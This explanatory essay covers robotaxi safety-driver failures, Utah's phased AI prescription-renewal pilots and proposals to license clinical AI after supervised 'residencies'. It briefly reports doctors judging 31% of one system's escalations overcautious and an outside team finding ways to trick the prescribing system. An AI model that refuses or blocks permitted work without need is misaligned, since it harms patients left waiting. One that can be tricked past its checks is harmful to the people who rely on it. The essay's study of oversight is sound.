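Until robotaxis go driverless, testing them depends on a safety driver who is paying attention. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before the crash.

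The board blamed the driver for being distracted by a phone, and Uber for failing to monitor its safety drivers and guard against their complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. These changes removed two layers of supervision without good evidence that the remaining one worked.

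A resident's supervisor usually has something to do, whereas a safety driver may watch a car drive correctly for hours. As the software improves, the job becomes duller and the supervision less reliable. A clean test record may therefore mean that the software made no mistakes, or that an inattentive driver missed its mistakes and, by luck, they caused no harm.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving business two years later. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

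### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

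Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that staff had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had probably tried to, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, relying on the video to show it.

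On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension moved it back to direct supervision. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, and Cruise never returned to driverless service in California.

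An engineer can correct how software classifies a collision, but regulators also depend on the company to tell them what happened. Hospital supervisors look for truthfulness in residents for the same reason. With a robotaxi, regulators need the people who run it to be truthful, and the car's safe miles don't show whether they are, however many it has driven.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that staff couldn't keep up. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day,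 so they handled the outage most of the time.

Each car's request for help was sensible, but so many at once caused trouble for the fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each takes a minute to answer. Seventeen people can handle that, but if a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car, the company suddenly needs about 170. Residents in different hospitals rarely all call the same attending at once, but copies of the same software in the same city may all need help at the same time.

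Waymo resumed service the next day and announced an update that would give its cars more information about power cuts. Regulators did not have to restore any permission, because the company had withdrawn the cars itself.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Freeways produced a failure that recurred. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, because several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. (In a software recall, the company usually sends the cars an update instead of bringing them to a workshop.)

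On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state over safety once earlier in 2026. The company also stopped freeway rides elsewhere, which California's order didn't require. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

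Waymo then issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they cover 4,488 cars, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. One recall addresses cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other addresses cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but at the end of November it still had no fix for it.

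No one could have seen this problem in the injury record, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and a car that drives into an empty work zone without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. The ban was also narrow, as a good remediation plan is, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla went through the stages faster and published less. When it began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026, it began offering some Austin rides without an employee on board. Texas required no permit like California's when the service started. In California, where Tesla had no permit for driverless testing, it kept a driver at the wheel.

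Moving the employee out of the driver's seat before removing them altogether is a reasonable intermediate step, but it is hard to know what Tesla learned from it. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo has voluntarily published its driverless mileage. Without Tesla's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate or judge how strong its case was for removing the monitor.

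### The version, the fleet and the company

These permissions cover different things. Waymo's Safety Board approves a version of the software on a particular vehicle. The DMV licenses the company to operate stated vehicles in a stated domain, and generally lets the company decide whether each new release is ready. The crash record describes the fleet over many software versions.

The withdrawals varied in the same way.

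| Event | Who acted | What the company could still do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Arizona, against the company | Nothing on the state's public roads | Tests resumed in Pittsburgh with two employees per car |
| Cruise, 2023 | California, against the company's driverless permits | Test with safety drivers | Driverless service in California never resumed |
| Power cut, 2025 | Waymo, for its San Francisco fleet | Operate in other cities | Service resumed the next day |
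| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | California, for one type of road | Operate on city streets | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

A software fault affects every car running the same version, which is why Waymo had to recall its whole fleet over the mistakes of a few cars. A successful fix also reaches every car, whereas a hospital has to retrain residents one at a time. But engineers then have to check the new version for faults that earlier ones didn't have.

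KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the freeway restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. The most useful evidence of a correction would come from driving near freeway closures, since another ten million miles on open freeways would show almost nothing about how the cars handle closures. If cars with safety drivers met 300 varied freeway closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 1% per closure.

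## Utah's phased trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually step back from supervising an AI system that renews prescriptions, much as robotaxi companies remove their safety drivers in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through the system, which is made by Doctronic, a telehealth company. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In later phases, doctors check renewals afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, includes a "digital residency" among its long-term ideas for licensing AI.

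### What the system may do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The terms of the trial are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions written by a licensed clinician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants and blood thinners.

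Patients first prove who they are and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests. It recommends a renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines.

The system must escalate a case to a doctor if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing a complication. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. These last two routes matter because they don't depend on the system detecting which cases need a doctor.

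### Three phases and the number 250

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | Nearest supervision level for a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Level 3, with every finding checked |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | Level 4, with a report the same day or the next |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Level 4, with spot checks |

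Accounts of the trial differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies in total or to each type of drug. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category, but the signed agreement mentions only the first 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the trial was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

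The new rule is closer to how hospitals entrust residents with one activity at a time. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills could have allowed the system to renew blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the new groups follow those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

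Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. The office doesn't list this requirement among the terms it has changed.

The third phase depends on small samples. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. Doctors who check 5% of the renewals would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of that month's ten mistakes, and those who check 10% would have about a 65% chance. The office would have to rely on patients and pharmacists to report most of the others.

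### Results from the first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%.

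A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second doctor sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputes. This could only raise the score, because the second doctor didn't review renewals that the first had approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed those and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 86% of the system's recommendations, although at least one would still have accepted 97%. The original 91% is therefore the fairer measure of how often a doctor agreed.

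All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Hospitals also use their own staff to judge residents, but these doctors were judging their own company's product. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. If the 91% came from 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. If it came from 250, the range would be 87% to 94%.

Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. The office welcomed that caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but the results so far come from the system before any such tuning. A more permissive version would need its own track record, just as a robotaxi does after a major update.

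After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team had found ways to trick the system, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial benefited patients.

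The trial was still in phase one in August 2026, although ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state had started an independent review of the results by then, but Fierce Healthcare reported no findings from it. The trial's first term ran until October 2026. The office's Q&A list, which also covers pilots approved that month, mentions neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

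### Legion Health's pass marks

The Doctronic agreement uses the concordance rate, the share of cases in which doctors agree with the system, as a benchmark for moving to the next phase, but doesn't set a minimum rate. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, does set a minimum. The Legion agreement covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). The system must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

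According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's results would have fallen short of the 98% threshold even after the second review.

More than 98% of 250 means at most four disagreements, since five would be exactly 98%. If *p* is the chance that a doctor disagrees with any one decision, and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly *k* disagreements is

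C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 250. Adding up the results for *k* from 0 to 4 gives the chance of passing. The second gate works the same way, with 1,000 cases and at most nine disagreements.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Below 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | Below 1% |
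| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

At the first gate, a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time, while one at 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The second gate would almost certainly stop the 97% system, but by then it would be issuing prescriptions before a doctor had seen them. On average, doctors would disagree with 30 of the 1,000.

Repeated attempts would further increase the chance that a substandard system passes the first gate. A system at 97% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five fresh batches of 250. Under the office's general policy, a company that misses a benchmark does not advance, so it matters how much the company must change before it can try again.

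### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial. Its members had learned of the trial only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

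The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. Officials also complained that the letter, signed by 11 of the 14 members, should have come out of a public meeting. The doctor's check is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the patient may get the drug before any doctor reads the case.

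The board may also have compared the system with a better refill process than most patients get. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out that doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of refill requests without reviewing each one closely. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The office concedes, though, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the trial covers.

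The board and the office later set up a joint working group. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners, the memo proposed that patients answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor regularly.

National organisations supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that doctors under pressure to work fast may simply approve what the system recommends. It wanted companies to document when doctors override the AI, and objected that the evidence for such systems came largely from simulations and the companies' own studies. For example, Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the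 study, and urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a prescription.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that the AI's agreement with doctors does not by itself establish safety, and it wanted evaluators to look for missed problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results for disadvantaged groups.

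Critics also asked who would be responsible for a mistake. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear on this, according to TechTarget. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. An attending physician, by contrast, keeps ultimate responsibility for a resident's patients. Patients can still sue, and in its memo the office proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice.

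### New pilots in October 2026

By mid-2026 the office had about 40 more proposals to consider. In October the state announced several new pilots along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company, August AI, will renew prescriptions, and another, Expect Fitness, will design pelvic floor exercises. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

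Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its system can start a treatment. It diagnoses mild acne from photographs and a questionnaire, and chooses among approved creams and gels. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The system then treats 500 more on its own, with a doctor reviewing the cases daily, and after that doctors check a weekly sample. (The state's own account has two doctors approving each of the first prescriptions, then weekly reviews and monthly samples.)

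To advance, Nolla's system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that block treatment for groups such as children and pregnant women. Having a separate rule for dangerous errors improves on measuring agreement alone, because a high agreement rate over many easy cases can hide a few serious mistakes. But only patients who should be stopped can test that rule. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the system stops all five, its miss rate could still be as high as 45% under the exact version of the rule of three.

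The state also requires Nolla to return to full human review after a severe adverse event, much as a hospital puts a resident back under closer supervision. Utah can't settle whether federal law allows the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

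### Whether agreement with doctors measures safety

How often doctors agree with the system is quick to measure, and a low rate is a clear warning. If careful doctors reject one renewal in five, nobody should let the system work alone. A high rate is harder to interpret, because doctors may have approved the system's mistakes.

Doctronic's reviewers judged each case on the information the system had collected. According to the office's memo, a prescription database leaves out information such as lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent hospital stays. Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes, and a clinic's blood test shows that her kidneys are failing. She feels well and hasn't heard the result, so she tells the system that nothing has changed. The system recommends a renewal, and the doctor agrees after reading her answers. The case counts towards the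 pass mark, although a doctor with her full record would have stopped the drug.

Hospitals avoid this problem by checking charts and test results as well as supervisors' forms, as the committee did with Visser, the invented obstetrics resident. Utah could similarly take a random sample of approved renewals, obtain the patients' full records with their consent, and have an outside doctor decide each case without seeing the AI's recommendation. Encouraging patients to share their records, as recommended in the memo, would make this easier.

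Hiding the recommendation would also help with automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Suppose attentive doctors would reject 3% of a system's decisions, but tired ones notice only half of those. Measured agreement would then rise from 97% to 98.5%, and the system's chance of passing Legion's first gate from 13% to 68%, even though the system is no safer. The office could test the reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

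A very high pass mark may reward inattentive reviewing. The state's slides report that doctors agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. If that was about 91% of the time, a human doctor in the system's place would almost certainly fail Legion's first gate. Doctors may agree more often about stable psychiatric prescriptions, which would make a 98% pass mark reasonable. Legion's reviewers could check this by deciding some of the same cases independently before anyone uses their agreement as a pass mark.

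Patient outcomes would be the most direct evidence of safety. Researchers could compare patients in the trial with similar people who renewed in the usual way, counting hospital admissions, harmful drug interactions and days without medicine. Days without medicine matter because refusing or delaying a refill can also hurt someone. Serious harm should be rare with these drugs, so the trial would need to be large. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 24 in 10,000.

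## Proposals to license clinical AI after a supervised period

Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company whose AI system treats patients. Several doctors and policy researchers propose replacing such agreements with a licence, which a system would earn by passing an examination and then working under supervision. Some call the supervised period a residency.

### Two plans for an AI residency

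The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that language models are hard to regulate this way. One model can attempt many clinical tasks, and it is unclear which company answers to the regulator when one builds the model, another adapts it and a third adds plug-ins. They propose licensing AI systems much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision.

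Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their plan. An AI system would first pass "AI national board examinations" for its intended tasks. It would then go through a supervised pilot, the "residency", in a health system accredited for the purpose. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, as it does with doctors. A board could later put the system on probation, require a patch or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the licence was restricted, and for riskier functions. The developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

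Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the national licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then work in the clinic under the supervision of human clinicians, who would review the cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. A new federal office would run the licensing system, and developers' fees would pay for it.

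The examination would probably screen out few current systems, since a version of ChatGPT reached a passing score in 2023. Most unsuitable systems would therefore have to be caught during the supervised period. Tying the licence to one setting also makes sense, because a system that works well in one hospital may fail in another. Bergman cites a widely used sepsis-prediction program, whose vendor's good results did not guarantee that it would work well elsewhere.

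In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the Bressman plan, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the plan a clever thought experiment and like its flexibility. But they think a central regulator will still have to check each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also doubt that liability is settled, or that bodies like medical boards could acquire the expertise to judge software.

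The FDA is considering a similar approach, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on "competency-based" regulation. The idea was loosely inspired by the way clinicians earn their credentials, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). Developers would first test a product on benchmarks, then confirm the results with real patients' data, actors playing patients or a trial in a clinic. The product might be compared with a panel of clinicians or, as DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports, with the median clinician in practice. The paper is not a draft rule, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

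### A model bill for the states

The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has written a bill that states could adopt without waiting for Congress. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license the company that runs the AI service and attach one of four autonomy levels to the license.

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, such as giving information, when the company chooses to have one anyway |
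| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Diagnoses or treats while a licensed human supervises and can intervene |
| L3 | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human supervising each case |

Every new licence is provisional, normally for at least two years. To earn a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. The company can use the same kind of evidence to apply to move from L2 to L3.

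The bill's summary describes this as medicine's traditional path of supervised practice, but the supervision is weaker than in either residency plan. The state official in charge may require doctors to review a set number of cases, but doesn't have to. The bill also allows provisional licences at L3, so a system could begin unsupervised. If the official misses the deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, the company gets a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. A resident would stay under supervision if a hospital committee had not finished reading their file. Any general rule that materially restricts what these systems may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board.

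### Entrustment for AI tools in medical schools

Medical educators have applied their own entrustment method to the AI tools they use for teaching. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including Olle ten Cate, 2025) proposes that schools judge a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence before giving it a task such as screening applications. Integrity here means transparency and honesty, and benevolence means consistency with ethical principles. The paper also proposes a version of the entrustment scale for AI.

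Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, define levels of AI use from clerical help (level 1) to informing a competency committee's decisions about trainees (level 5), and rule out letting AI make such decisions alone. The levels rank tasks by the damage an unnoticed error would do, so a higher level means more supervision, unlike on a resident's scale, where it means less. A school can use the levels to decide how closely to check a tool, but a tool doesn't move to a higher level because of a good record.

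Patil and colleagues also explain where the comparison with trainees fails. Unlike a resident, an AI tool doesn't learn from a supervisor's corrections and isn't morally accountable for the results. It may also get worse without warning when its developer updates it.

Developers can train a system through practice, though. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes AI agents that practised on simulated patients and were rewarded for accuracy, good management, communication and safety. Clinicians who did not know which system they were judging preferred the trained agent to the original model. This training changes the system, whereas the supervised period in the licensing plans tests how a finished system performs. If a developer did both at once, part of the performance record would describe earlier versions of the system.

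### What happened when people used the models

A randomised study from the University of Oxford gives the best reason to require more than an examination. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

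| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details and did not always pick the right one of the model's suggestions. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

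The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about what a patient leaves out. The participants were also acting out a written case, so they could not notice symptoms as a sick person would. But the result shows a weakness in any licence based on examinations, because the patients in Bergman's rural clinic would have to describe their own symptoms.

A supervised period would reveal this problem only if reviewers looked beyond the information the system had collected. They would have to question a sample of patients again and find out whether those patients had understood the advice and what they did next. Developers could also catch much of the problem before the pilot by testing the system with ordinary people, as Bean's team did.

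### When the model changes

Licensing a clinical AI on its supervised record assumes that the system has not changed since the supervised period. American device law has a procedure for planned changes. A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by filing a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one and what result it must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

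This works for a manufacturer that retrains its own scan-reading program once a year. It works less well for a company whose product runs on another developer's language model, because the company can't describe changes it doesn't know about. The FDA has asked whether contracts or technical controls could help such companies detect and respond to updates. A contract might require the developer to keep the old version available until the company has tested the new one.

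Performance can also decline without any change to the software, for instance when a clinic's patients change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, so they may miss this kind of drift. The agency is considering regular retesting and having clinicians review samples of cases. It has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

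Suppose the rural clinic's system completes 1,000 reviewed consultations without a serious error, which by the rule of three means an error rate of no more than 0.3%. Its developer then updates the model. The clinic can run the new version on the 1,000 saved cases. If the recommendation is the same in 960, doctors need to review only the other 40.

However, the saved cases contain patients' answers to the old version's questions. If the new version would have asked about chest pain and the old one didn't, the record won't contain the patient's answer. Only new consultations can test how the new version talks to patients. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day would need 20 working days to complete another 1,000 reviewed consultations. With monthly updates, the system would hardly ever leave supervision. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a full new trial, and a yearly renewal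 would come too late for most of them.

The Cicero Institute's bill requires companies to keep a record of every version for two years, so that an auditor can replay the logic behind a patient's treatment. But it exempts parts the company can't access, and names general-purpose language models as an example. For many products, the auditor would therefore have the company's instructions to the model but not the model itself.

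### Whether a doctor should check every decision

Both residency plans rely on clinicians to review the AI's work, at least for a time. Toro-Tobon et al. (2026) argue in the *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop* that such review can't be the final guarantee of safety. For example, a specialist might judge a cyst on a thyroid scan harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool may lead to a needless biopsy, but overruling it takes time to document and explain, and exposes the doctor to a lawsuit if the tool was right. Busy doctors therefore have reasons to agree even without automation bias. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) add in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system with many false alarms overloads its reviewers. They propose concentrating extra checks on the findings where an error would do most harm.

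Emanuel went further in August 2026 in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, written with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The four argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it makes care worse. They list five tasks at which AI already matches or beats doctors, including diagnosing patients and managing chronic disease. They also disagree with Wachter, Emanuel's co-author on the licensing plan, who thinks the best care will come from doctors aided by AI.

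The argument depends on how often doctors correct the system's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that doctors catch and put right, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

The table assumes that doctors catch half of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions.

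| Mistakes by the system alone, per 10,000 cases | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 590 |
| 200 | 198 |
| 100 | 149 |
| 10 | 105 |

Review reduces the number of mistakes if the system is wrong more than about 2% of the time, and increases it below that rate. Emanuel's conclusion therefore follows if the system is accurate enough and doctors don't get better at knowing when to accept its answers. But the table counts all mistakes equally. At 100 mistakes per 10,000, doctors would catch 50 and introduce 99. If the ones they caught were missed heart attacks and the ones they introduced were unnecessary blood tests, patients would be better off with review.

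Nobody has measured these rates well in ordinary practice. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the evidence came from simulated cases, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that few studies have taken place in real clinical settings. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual primary care company, could both profit if regulators accepted the argument.

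In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. AMA (2026) records a proposed resolution to seek a ban on independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His reply is partly about what patients want and who is responsible for their care, and a lower error rate wouldn't settle either question. But he doesn't show that a doctor's check prevents more mistakes than it causes.

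The AMA wants supervision to be permanent, both as a safeguard and to keep someone responsible. The licensing plans use it as an initial safeguard that also produces the evidence for removing it. Bergman wants supervision to end eventually because requiring a doctor to check every case limits how many patients a clinic can treat. Emanuel's two articles are compatible if supervision is temporary, since a system could work under review until it was shown to perform better alone.

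A concordance rate can't show that an AI is better than its supervisors, because every disagreement counts against the AI, even when a second doctor sides with it, as happened in most of Utah's disputed renewals. Researchers would instead have to judge the independent decisions of both by patient outcomes.

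## AI agents in legal and office work, and whether a supervised record carries over

A small English law firm that collects debts also has to decide how long a professional should keep checking everything its AI system produces.

### Garfield and the solicitor who reads its letters

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield, the first firm in England and Wales to provide legal services purely through AI. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built the system to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A user uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent. It drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and can prepare the court papers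 up to trial.

The client has to approve every step, and Young planned to check every document during a gradual launch, then move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. His check matters more for legal mistakes, because a client can spot a wrong date on an invoice but probably not a breach of the court's rules. The SRA says that the system can't propose case law, which language models sometimes invent, and that named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces.

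Young does not seem to have made that move yet. A later court ruling, *Mazur*, held that unauthorised staff may only support an authorised lawyer in conducting litigation. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young responded that a solicitor still checked each document before it went out, and that he would hire more solicitors if he could no longer read them all. In July 2026, Wooff's *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* still described him as reviewing the AI's work and handling escalations.

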